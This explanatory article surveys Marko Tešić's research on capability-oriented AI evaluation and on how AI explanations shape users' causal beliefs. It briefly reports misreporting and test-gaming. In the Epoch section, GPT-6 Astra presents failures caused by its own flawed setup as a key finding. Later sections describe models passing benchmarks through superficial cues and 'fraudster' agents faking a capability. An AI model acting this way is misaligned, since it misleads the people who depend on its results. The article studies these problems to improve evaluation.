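# Marko Tešić on capability-oriented evaluation of AI systems

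## Marko Tešić and the case for measuring capabilities

Marko Tešić is a cognitive scientist who studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and what to conclude from the results. Evaluators usually run a system on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. Tešić has argued, with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, the psychologist Lucy Cheke and others, that evaluators should also use the results to estimate what the system is capable of, because such an estimate can help predict how it will do on tasks nobody has tried it on.

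Tešić took a bachelor's degree in philosophy, a master's in logic and philosophy of science, and a doctorate in psychology and cognitive science. As a postdoctoral fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, he studied how explanations of AI predictions change people's beliefs. This work included experiments on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a system to give another output. He then joined the University of Cambridge, where he assessed the cognitive capabilities of AI systems and compared them with what particular jobs require. The OECD supported that research.

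By August 2026 he had moved to the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where he is a Senior AI Analyst, according to *Dr Marko Tešić*, his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He models the effects of AI on productivity and the workforce, assesses how widely organisations adopt it, and supports policy on AI skills. Two other Cambridge pages, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Marko Tesic* and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Marko Tešić*, still list him as a research associate. He does not appear to have published personal views on AI risk or AI policy.

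### From scores to capabilities

The argument depends on four terms. An *item* is a single question, task or scenario in a test. An *aggregate score* is a system's average result on all the items in a benchmark. A *capability* (some of the papers say "ability") is a lasting property of a system that determines how demanding a task of a given kind it can do. A *demand* is how much of a given capability an item requires. Evaluators can observe results on items, but they have to infer capabilities.

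An aggregate score depends on the test as well as on the system. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, wrote the average as a formula:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every item μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the set of items, R(π, μ) is the system's result on item μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that item. E is the expected value, which is used because a system may answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Percentage accuracy is the case where every result is 0 or 1 and every item has the same weight. Whoever builds the test chooses M and p, and a different choice can give a different Φ for the same system.

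*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of the results showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would sharply raise its accuracy without changing its ability to classify faces.

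An obvious remedy is to split the benchmark into domains and report a score for each. Tešić considers this an improvement, but not a sufficient one. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that scores 30% in Domain A and 80% in Domain B. If the items in B are easier, these scores do not show that the system is much better at B.

Suppose, for example, that the system solves 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, whichever domain they come from. If one item in seven is easy in Domain A and six in seven are easy in Domain B, the system will score 30% in A and 80% in B. The 50-point gap comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard items. Tešić and colleagues also pointed out that domain scores are a poor guide to new tests, because they carry over only to tests with the same domains and the same levels of difficulty.

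Evaluators in this example lack a measure of how demanding each item is. With one, they can look for the level of demand at which the system starts to fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explained the idea with a high jumper in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. If we know that an athlete has cleared 85% of the bars she has attempted, we still cannot tell whether she will clear the next one without knowing how high the earlier bars were and how high the next one is. If we know instead that her limit is two metres, we can predict that she will clear a bar at 1.90 metres and fail at three metres, even if she has never attempted either height. Her two-metre limit is her capability, and the height of the bar is the demand.

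Prunty and colleagues conceded that the analogy is simplistic. A task at work may require memory, reasoning and social understanding at once, so a useful description of a system has to be a capability profile, meaning its estimated levels on several capabilities.

Measuring capabilities is useful in practice because it makes failures predictable. Prunty and colleagues said that a less capable system whose failures depend on identifiable task demands is much easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. An organisation that knows where a system breaks down can keep it away from those tasks or pass them to a person. Otherwise it has to check everything, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

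All of this depends on AI systems having capabilities in the required sense. Tešić and colleagues describe a capability as intrinsic to the system, so it stays the same whichever items an evaluator picks. They also expect success to become less likely as demand rises. If a system passed easy items and very demanding ones but failed those in between, no single level would describe it, and they call such a pattern unrealistic. That assumption is safe for high jumpers but less obviously safe for AI systems, which Prunty and colleagues themselves describe as "jagged", meaning strong and weak in places where a human would not be. A profile can display jaggedness across capabilities, but jaggedness within one capability would be a real problem, and finding out how common it is requires data. Tešić's main tool for this is the measurement layout, a Bayesian model that infers capabilities from item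 results and item demands and then predicts results on new items.

### Where the idea comes from

Hernández-Orallo drew the distinction before Tešić's work on AI evaluation, in a 2014 lecture that he later developed into a journal article. He started from two definitions of AI. John McCarthy had called it the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and Marvin Minsky had called it the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Most research and testing followed Minsky's definition, and Hernández-Orallo called this kind of testing *task-oriented*. Such testing works well for a specialised system, but it also rewards whatever knowledge the designers build in for the task. He remarked that it was arguably the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue that beat Garry Kasparov.

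For general systems he wanted *ability-oriented* evaluation, which measures what a system can do, or learn to do, beyond the tasks it was built for. He acknowledged that this is harder, and discussed adapting psychologists' tests for humans and animals and using the mathematics of computation to derive tests of known difficulty. Tešić's papers follow the psychological approach more than the mathematical one.

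Burnell and colleagues made part of this case in *Science* in April 2023. Tešić was not among the sixteen authors, though four of them (Hernández-Orallo, Cheke, John Burden and Joel Leibo) have since written papers with him. Their proposals were mostly about reporting. They asked researchers to break results down by the features of items that affect performance, to design benchmarks that test specific capabilities and vary those features systematically, and to publish the result on every item with its annotations. Without results for each item, nobody outside the original team can estimate a capability from a published test, yet an analysis they cited found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

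### Six paradigms of AI evaluation

Capability-oriented work is a small part of AI evaluation. The best overview of where it fits is *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of which Tešić is joint first author with Burden and Lorenzo Pacchiardi. It annotates more than 125 papers on eleven dimensions. Some dimensions concern the goal of an evaluation, such as whether it measures performance, safety or fairness. Others concern its method, such as whether the tasks come from real use or from a designer. The rest concern the people involved: who they are, their discipline and why they are testing. The survey excludes research on the inner workings of AI systems and research on how people react to AI, which had been the subject of Tešić's fellowship.

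They sorted the papers into six paradigms, meaning groups of studies with similar methods, goals and assumptions. A few papers belong to more than one paradigm, so the counts add up to more than the number of papers.

| Paradigm | What it is for | Papers in the sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Comparing systems on a standard set of items | 72 (57%) | Results hold for one particular mix of items, and test items can leak into training data |
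| Evals | Finding unsafe behaviour, often by trying to provoke it | 13 (10%) | Finding no flaw does not show that a system is safe |
| Construct-Oriented | Measuring the underlying traits or capabilities that explain behaviour | 15 (12%) | Needs expertise and detailed modelling, and leans on theories of human psychology |
| Exploratory | Testing a hypothesis about how a system handles some kind of problem | 18 (14%) | Narrow, custom-made tests are hard to combine into a general account |
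| Real-World Impact | Measuring what happens when people use a system, often in trials | 4 (3.2%) | Slow compared with the pace of AI, and hard to organise |
| Test, Evaluation, Verification and Validation | Giving guarantees or bounds on a system's behaviour | 10 (7.9%) | Needs an understanding of the system that is often lacking |

The capability work belongs to the Construct-Oriented paradigm, which the authors at one point also call "Capability-oriented". Psychologists use the word *construct* for something they cannot observe directly and have to infer, such as working memory. This paradigm differs from benchmarking on two of the eleven dimensions. Construct-oriented researchers model something behind the observations rather than reporting the observations themselves. They also describe performance as a function of the item, for example of its difficulty, instead of summarising results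 as an average, as benchmarkers usually do. The authors admit that the borders are loose, since an average broken down by the capabilities that items need is already close to a rough function.

The percentages may not reflect the whole field, because the authors picked papers for variety and favoured the last five years. They warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented. Even so, the sample has nearly five benchmarking papers for every construct-oriented one, which gives some idea of how unusual Tešić's approach is.

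The survey is more even-handed than his other papers. Burden and colleagues do not rank the paradigms, and they recommend combining them when a question requires it. They also note that people mean different things by the same terms, such as "capability evaluations". Developers and regulators mean tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies that adopt AI mean tests of whether it can automate one of their tasks, but neither is exactly how Tešić uses the term.

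### What aggregate scores are good for

Aggregate scores are popular because anyone can read a percentage at a glance and use it to compare two systems. Burden and colleagues add that a standard test with an objective answer key gives every system the same conditions and makes progress easy to follow. For instance, the research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group used it to calculate that since September 2024 the best reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. A trend like that would be hard to see in a table of capability profiles.

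Averages are also easy to produce. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that annotating every item can take a lot of work, that choosing which features to annotate takes expertise, and that chance patterns can turn up when researchers split their data into small groups.

The average is sometimes the right number. If the items in a test match the tasks in real use, in kind and in proportion, then p in Hernández-Orallo's formula describes real use, and Φ is the success rate a user should expect. Burden and colleagues mention a pet image classifier, whose owner could reasonably rely on its score on a representative set of pictures.

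But general-purpose systems rarely meet this condition. An organisation can test only a fraction of the tasks it will give such a system, and Prunty and colleagues observe that real tasks tend to be more complex and varied than benchmark items. Burnell and colleagues did not want to abolish averages, but asked for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" them, and thought the effort should depend on how much harm a failure could do. This seems right. The average is still useful as a measure of overall progress, but it is a much weaker guide for choosing a system for a particular job.

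Epoch's own tests show how weak a guide the index is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output against the standards they apply to employees, and a model's score is the share of those standards it meets. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The index was a good guide up to that point, since it also placed the two models close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable at 164.

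The newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, followed in November and again roughly tied on the index. But on Epoch's tasks, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, which scored 65%. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The earlier versions, compared a month before, had also nearly tied on the index, but they had tied at work too.

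But Epoch's work score is also an average, taken over one organisation's tasks, and Hong and colleagues warned that models may be earning their points on the easier parts of the rubric. This is the same problem as with Domain A and Domain B. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. The mistake could reflect weak planning, poor knowledge of how such models work, or a failure to check its own results. A manager would expect trouble on different tasks depending on the cause, but an average of 65% is consistent with any of the three.

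## Experiments on how AI explanations change people's beliefs

Before he worked on evaluation, Tešić ran experiments on how people's beliefs change when they read an AI system's explanations of its outputs. Many AI researchers have tried to make systems provide such explanations, because a prediction alone, like an average score, doesn't include reasons.

Experiments on explanations can measure what a person believes about the world (for example, that a master's degree raises pay), how convinced they are by someone else's claim, or how much they trust the person or system making the claim. An explanation can change any of these without changing the others.

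### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications and turns Tom down. A counterfactual explanation would be that if Tom's salary had been at least £30,000, the system would have offered him the loan. Developers use explanations like this for transparency, since Tom learns that his salary counted against him and what salary would have been enough. They also use them for *recourse*, which means showing people how to get a different result.

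Counterfactual explanations pose a difficulty because people also use counterfactuals to talk about causes. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) gives the example of a runner who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People are more inclined to blame the painkiller if she could have taken another one without that side effect.

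Most predictive systems, however, learn only correlations. A developer supplies past data on some features X and an outcome Y, and training finds a function of X whose output is close to Y. This procedure doesn't check whether X causes Y. The outcome may instead cause a feature, and methods for keeping the model simple may drop a feature that does cause the outcome.

In the loan example, a causal reading is mostly harmless because the bank acts on the system's output, so a higher salary would get Tom the loan. A causal reading is riskier when a system predicts something that its output does not determine, such as how much Tom earns.

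### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist at Birkbeck, tested this in two online experiments with 364 people in total. Participants imagined that their friend Tom had asked them for advice on getting a higher salary. They then considered nine factors. Some plausibly cause higher pay, such as an advanced degree. Others seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, and a few are more likely to be effects of high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

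The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group (30 people) read nothing about AI. The prediction group (31) read that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group (32) read the same prediction, plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor. The explanation for the plant was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one.

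For each factor, all participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that factor to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of earning more. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation to measure causal belief, because someone can expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without thinking that Tom should rent a penthouse to get a raise.

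The explanation group gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups (both p < 0.001), while the control and prediction groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. Compared with the control group, both AI groups expected the factors to predict salary better, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn concluded that the explanations had changed beliefs about causes, and that changed beliefs about prediction could not account for this.

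The effect was small (η² = 0.03), with the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Tešić and Hahn plotted the average ratings but did not give the numbers, so the effect is hard to express in points on the rating scale. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the advanced degree and the choice of public or private sector (p = 0.12), which the control group already rated highly. The effect came from the other seven factors, where a causal reading is least justified.

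The prediction group read that they did not know how important each factor was to the system, while the explanation group learned that any one of the nine could flip the prediction. Some of the effect may come from learning that a factor is important rather than from the counterfactual wording. A fourth group given the same information in another form, such as a list of how heavily the system weighed each factor, would have helped separate these two causes.

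### What the warning changed

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and tested a correction. Half of the participants read a note, which appeared on its own page and again before the questions. The control group read a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation. The prediction group read that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it. The explanation group read this and also read that the system's explanations were about those correlations. This made six groups of 44 to 46 people.

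Without the note, explanations again raised recommendation ratings above those of both other groups. With it, the explanation group's ratings were significantly lower (p = 0.01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only a prediction (p = 0.63). The note did not significantly change how well people expected the factors to predict salary (p = 0.59), and a good correction should leave those expectations intact.

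Even with the note, however, the explanation group was more willing to recommend the factors than either control group (p ≤ 0.002). Unlike in the first experiment, the prediction alone also raised ratings above the control group's. The note did not significantly lower those ratings (p = 0.39). The note therefore seems to have removed most of what the explanation added, but people still treated a factor as more of a cause once they knew that an AI system used it.

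In the penthouse example, the explanation is that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. This can be true of the model if most of the penthouse tenants in its data are well paid. A reader may wrongly conclude that moving into a penthouse would help Tom earn more, when in reality people can usually rent one because they already earn a high salary. The warning cautions readers against drawing that conclusion, but does not dispute the statement about the model.

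But a general warning doesn't identify which factors are real causes. Tešić and Hahn found that the ratings fell for almost all nine factors, so the note seems to have made people more cautious generally. Explanations that take the causes of high pay into account would help Tom more. Researchers have done some work on this, but the great majority of methods for generating counterfactual explanations ignore causal structure.

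### Whether counterfactual explanations help

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin asked whether counterfactual explanations are more useful than causal ones. Their participants studied 16 decisions by an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Other groups studied an app that judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle.

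In the first experiment, 177 participants then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases. Those who had read counterfactual explanations had rated them more helpful but predicted the decisions no better. Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 173 other participants decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those with counterfactual explanations agreed with the app slightly more often overall, though agreement was higher with counterfactual explanations on only eight of the 16 cases and with causal ones on six.

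These results do not conflict with those of Tešić and Hahn, because the Dublin group measured how well people had learned what the app would decide, or what they should decide themselves. A causal reading was also correct in the alcohol task, because drinking more raises blood alcohol, so it would not mislead people there as it does about penthouses.

The two sets of experiments are most closely related on the question of familiarity. Tešić and Hahn expected their effect to be at least as large in domains that people know little about. They did not test this, but the last two Dublin experiments make it plausible. The app's decisions and explanations in those experiments were all wrong, and participants found the explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. Most people know that an empty stomach does not keep a driver under the limit, but they lack the knowledge to check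 an explanation about a chemical's exposure rating.

### Explanations from people

Explaining a claim also gives some evidence of how much the explainer knows. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments on this, with people, not AI systems, as the explainers. The first showed that explanations made claims more convincing, and the other four used short dialogues. In one, Dave says that the Black Death subsided mostly through quarantines. In the explanation condition, his colleague Jimmy asks "How so?" and Dave answers that people kept away from the infected, stayed at home or fled to the country.

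In the second experiment, 52 participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in the claim and how reliable they thought the speaker was. An explanation raised average confidence from 51 to 62 and perceived reliability from 45 to 58. To check that people were not copying one answer into the other, Tešić and Hahn ran a third experiment with 121 participants. Each participant gave only one of the ratings, and an explanation still raised both average confidence and perceived reliability.

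The fifth and largest experiment, with 959 participants, also varied the speaker's expertise. Dave, for example, was either a high school student or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. These were the average ratings of confidence in the claims:

| Speaker | Claim only | Claim with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 49 | 60 |
| Expert | 65 | 70 |

An explanation made a novice's claim about 11 points more convincing, but an expert's only 5 points more. As a result, a novice who explained a claim was nearly as convincing as an expert who asserted it without explanation. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about explanations from a source whose expertise is unknown.

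Tešić and Hahn also estimated from the second experiment that about 90% of an explanation's effect on belief came through perceived reliability. This estimate is less certain because the same 52 people rated both their belief in the claim and Dave's reliability. Some may have rated Dave as more reliable because they found the claim convincing. The two experiments that varied expertise show that a speaker's expertise affects belief, but they do not confirm the 90% figure.

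The experiments used only good explanations, which people in earlier research had rated between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7, so a poor explanation might make a claim less believable. Prior knowledge sometimes mattered more than any explanation. In the third experiment, participants judged speakers who explained how vaccines work to be slightly less reliable on average than speakers who did not. Many participants who saw no explanation had written that the claim matched what they already knew.

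### Explaining away

Tešić's work on reliability began in his doctoral thesis, *Explanation and argument* (2020), where he proposed that researchers should study explanations and arguments together. Much of the thesis is about *explaining away*, a pattern of reasoning in which two independent causes could each account for the same event, and evidence for one makes the other less likely.

For example, suppose somebody tosses two fair coins out of sight, and a lamp lights if at least one lands heads. Three of the four possible outcomes light the lamp, and the first coin is heads in two of those three. Once we see the light, the probability that the first coin is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin is heads, this accounts for the light, and the probability that the first coin is heads falls back to 1/2.

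People often make a smaller adjustment than probability theory requires. Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2020), in *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*, considered two habits that could explain this. In a *diagnostic split*, people divide the credit for the event between its possible causes, which gives each coin 1/2. Under a *propensity interpretation*, they treat the probability as a fixed tendency of the coin, so it stays at 1/2 whatever happens to the lamp. Both habits leave people at 1/2 when they should be at 2/3, so they have nothing to revise when they learn about the second coin. Someone who reasons this way could accept a second explanation for an event without becoming less sure of the first.

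### From online experiments to real use

Random assignment shows that the explanations caused the differences between groups, but not that the same thing happens when people use a real system. Tešić and Hahn's participants earned a small fee for advising an imaginary friend, and the salary experiments took them between eight and nine minutes on average. Giving a high rating had no consequences for them. Someone about to spend a year's savings on a degree would probably look for other information first, and a loan officer might know from experience which factors matter. The experiments also did not follow participants afterwards, so it is unknown how long the false beliefs or the effect of the warning lasted.

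Another difference is how much attention people pay to the explanations. Tešić and Hahn repeated the explanation, and any warning, just before the questions. But in the online study reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that many participants spent little time on an AI system's explanations. Misleading explanations and warnings may therefore both have less effect in everyday use than they did in the salary experiments.

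Language models now write many of the explanations people read, and recent experiments have begun to test them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts meant to show how an AI system had reached its output. They rated their own understanding and their trust in the AI significantly higher when a language model's written explanation accompanied the charts. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found a similar pattern among people using AI to check computer code. Their trust averaged 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation.

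Both results are about what people felt, which may not show whether an explanation helped them. In the Dublin experiments, people preferred counterfactual explanations that did not help them predict the app's output any better. Higher trust is only useful if the system deserves it. Neither result shows whether a language model's explanation would leave readers with false beliefs about causes, as the fixed sentences about Tom did. It might well have a larger effect, because a model can add a plausible mechanism, much as Dave did when Jimmy asked him how quarantines had worked. Researchers could test this by rerunning the salary experiment with explanations written by a language model.

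## Inferring capabilities from test results

Tešić's experiments with Tom were about people who mistook a correlation for a cause. AI systems can also rely on correlations to pass tests, in which case a high score doesn't show that they have the capability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

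### Answers that word counts can predict

In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), joint first authors Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Tešić, with Cheke and other colleagues, looked for such shortcuts in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answer from superficial features of the question, mostly counts of single words and two-word phrases, plus measures of how readable and varied the text was. A classifier like this can't reason about law or space, so if it predicts the answers well, a system can pass the benchmark without that reasoning.

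The benchmarks offered between two and seven possible answers, so the researchers used Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers the classifier got right, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share it would get right by guessing. κ is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1 when it gets every answer right. On nine of the 19 benchmarks, κ was above 0.2, which the researchers treated as small but detectable agreement. It was above 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying, a legal benchmark, and on SpaceNLI, which tests spatial reasoning. On a benchmark with two equally common answers, a κ of 0.6 means getting 80% right. Counts of single words worked best for Corporate Lobbying, and adding two-word phrases helped on SpaceNLI.

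To find out whether language models use these cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues checked whether 44 models did better on the items that the classifier had got right than on those it had got wrong. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer. After a correction for testing 11 developers, the p-values were between 0.059 and 0.089, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for other developers was weaker or absent, though many of them had only two models in the study.

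The items that the classifier got right might also just be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubted this, because only some developers' models showed the pattern, but they called their evidence inconclusive. Researchers could settle the question by rewriting items so that the cues point to the wrong answer. Earlier researchers did this to a benchmark on which the language model BERT had learned to use the word "not" as a cue, and the model's accuracy became poor.

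These results date from October 2024, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) later found a broader problem with benchmarks. They examined 20, and none had items that both varied enough in how much they demanded of the capabilities the benchmark claimed to measure and demanded little of other capabilities. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to measure medical calculation, but its results depended more on whether a model could find the relevant details in a long patient record.

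### Measurement layouts

When a test item requires several capabilities, a failure doesn't show which of them was missing. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues developed measurement layouts to deal with this. Tešić did not co-write the paper, but in 2024 he taught a tutorial on the method with four of its authors at AAAI, a major AI conference.

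Suppose a virtual agent has to fetch a reward that has disappeared behind one of three walls, with ramps in the way. It needs object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. It also has to remember which wall the reward is behind, and get there. If it fails, it could be lacking any of these abilities. But if it passes hard tests of memory and navigation, the likely reason for the failure is a lack of object permanence.

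A measurement layout turns this reasoning into equations. Researchers first write down which capabilities each item requires and how they combine. For a single capability *c* and demand *d*, they might use a logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(c − d)</sup>)

An agent with a capability of 3 then has a 73% chance of meeting a demand of 2 and a 27% chance of meeting a demand of 4. If an item makes both demands, each on a separate capability of 3, and neither capability can make up for the other, the layout multiplies the two chances to get 20%.

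The researchers start with no view about the agent's capabilities and use Bayes' rule to find the levels that best fit its results, with a margin of uncertainty for each. They then put those levels and the demands of a new item into the same equations to calculate the agent's probability of success. A layout can also allow for biases, such as a tendency to turn left, and for random noise.

Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which virtual agents had to find rewards in an arena. One entrant, Juohmaru, succeeded on 54% of the tasks and failed more often as rewards got smaller and further away, as expected of an agent with limited capability. Another, sparklemotion, succeeded on 36%, but its failures did not follow the tasks' demands in this way. The layout gave it low capabilities and a higher noise level, a sign that capability levels describe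 it badly. On tasks left out of the analysis, the layout predicted an agent's results better than its average score did, at least for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time.

Nobody knew the true capabilities of these entrants, so the researchers split into two teams and ran another test with simulated agents. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the second tried to work these out from the agents' results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did well with agents that had a single specific weakness, but it missed the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible.

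A layout can only distinguish between the explanations its designers have included. If they leave out a shortcut, an agent that uses it will appear to have the capability, which is the Clever Hans problem again. Burden and colleagues think the biggest challenge in building layouts is the need for detailed knowledge of the tasks and well-designed tests.

Using an assessor avoids much of this work. Researchers train it on a system's past results to predict new ones without estimating capabilities, so they don't have to decide how memory and navigation combine. Tešić and colleagues object that what an assessor learns depends on the mix of items in its training data, so even a simple one doesn't measure a capability. But an assessor could predict better than a layout when a system fails some easy items and passes harder ones that need the same capability, because most layouts rule out that pattern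 from the start.

### The Melting Pot contest

Tešić and colleagues used a measurement layout to analyse the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams submitted AI agents for tests of cooperation. Each scenario put a team's agents on a two-dimensional map with other agents chosen by the organisers, and the score was the average reward per submitted agent. The final round used 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Teams could enter more than once, and the analysis covered 26 entries.

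The organisers had marked each scenario for 16 yes-or-no demands, such as whether it called for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues dropped three that duplicated others and six that were not associated with lower scores. The remaining seven were reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, teaching, time pressure, dealing with newcomers and acting as a visitor.

They then fitted a separate model to each entry. For demand *j* in scenario *i*, the model uses

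λ<sub>ij</sub> = (1 − δ<sub>ij</sub>) · ρ + δ<sub>ij</sub> · θ<sub>j</sub>

where δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the demand is present and 0 if it is absent. So a demand contributes the matching ability, θ<sub>j</sub>, when it is present, and the entry's "base chance", ρ, when it is absent. Multiplying the seven contributions gives the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.5 on every demand, while entry B has a base chance of 0.8 and an ability of 0.9. These are their expected scores:

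| Demands present | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 | 0.8⁷ = 0.21 |
| One | 0.9⁶ × 0.5 = 0.27 | 0.8⁶ × 0.9 = 0.24 |
| Two | 0.9⁵ × 0.5² = 0.15 | 0.8⁵ × 0.9² = 0.27 |

Although B is much better at cooperating, A wins when a scenario has no demands or one, and B wins only when it has two. A contest with few demands per scenario therefore favours entries like A.

Tešić and colleagues found that, among the top entries, those with higher scores had higher base chances, while some with lower scores had more ability in reciprocity and following conventions. The organisers had already reported that the winner used a hard-coded strategy tailored to particular maps. Tešić and colleagues suggested that other leading entries, including some that had learned their behaviour, may also have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage.

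### How much the contest analysis shows

The link between high scores and high base chances comes partly from the formula. The base chance enters once for every absent demand, so it can count up to seven times, while each ability counts at most once. Since most demands were rare, an entry that did well overall almost had to get a high base chance. Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when no demands are present, but a base chance of 0.9 gives an expected score of only 0.48 in that case.

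Tešić and colleagues used the contest results to decide which demands to keep, and then used the same results to estimate abilities. They dropped six demands because these didn't lower scores, but some of the six may involve real cooperation that the top entries were good at. The model includes no ability for this, so it would be counted in the base chance instead. They acknowledge that such demands might represent important capabilities, but had too little data to include them.

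Some of the ability labels are also uncertain. Time pressure was present in exactly the same scenarios as partner choice and ostracism, and teaching in the same ones as sanctioning. An entry with a high "teaching" ability may have been good at punishing bad behaviour instead.

To check the layouts, Tešić and colleagues compared the layouts' predictions with those of three assessors: a linear regression and two machine-learning models, XGBoost and TabPFN. For most entries, both the layouts and the assessors did better than predicting the entry's average score, but for several entries neither predicted well. The researchers reported capability profiles only for entries where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores (an R² above 0.25), which is a low threshold.

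This test, too, probably used scenarios that were also in the training data. The researchers averaged scores over blocks of five rounds, which gave most entries 16 blocks per scenario, and trained each of those models on 653 of the 816 blocks. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they must have split at least one scenario between the training and test data. A random split would have done this to nearly every scenario.

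The hard-coded strategy is documented only for the winner. Other entries with high base chances may have exploited the contest, or they may just have been good at moving around and collecting rewards. Tešić and colleagues accept that general competence could be part of the explanation. Their analysis gives good reason to doubt that the contest ranked entries by how well they cooperate, but much less reason to think that teams other than the winner exploited it.

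### Rating demands with rubrics

The Melting Pot demands were either present or absent, and they applied to only one contest. Zhou and colleagues wanted scales that would work for any text-based task. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more, and used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks. Cheke and Hernández-Orallo are among the study's 26 authors. Tešić is not, but he later used its method to compare AI systems with what work requires.

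Eleven rubrics cover general capabilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. Five people also rated a sample of items. Their agreement with each other averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86.

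Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the items. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the study, gave the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of a set of natural science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If they had repeated the hardest items in that set 500 times, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

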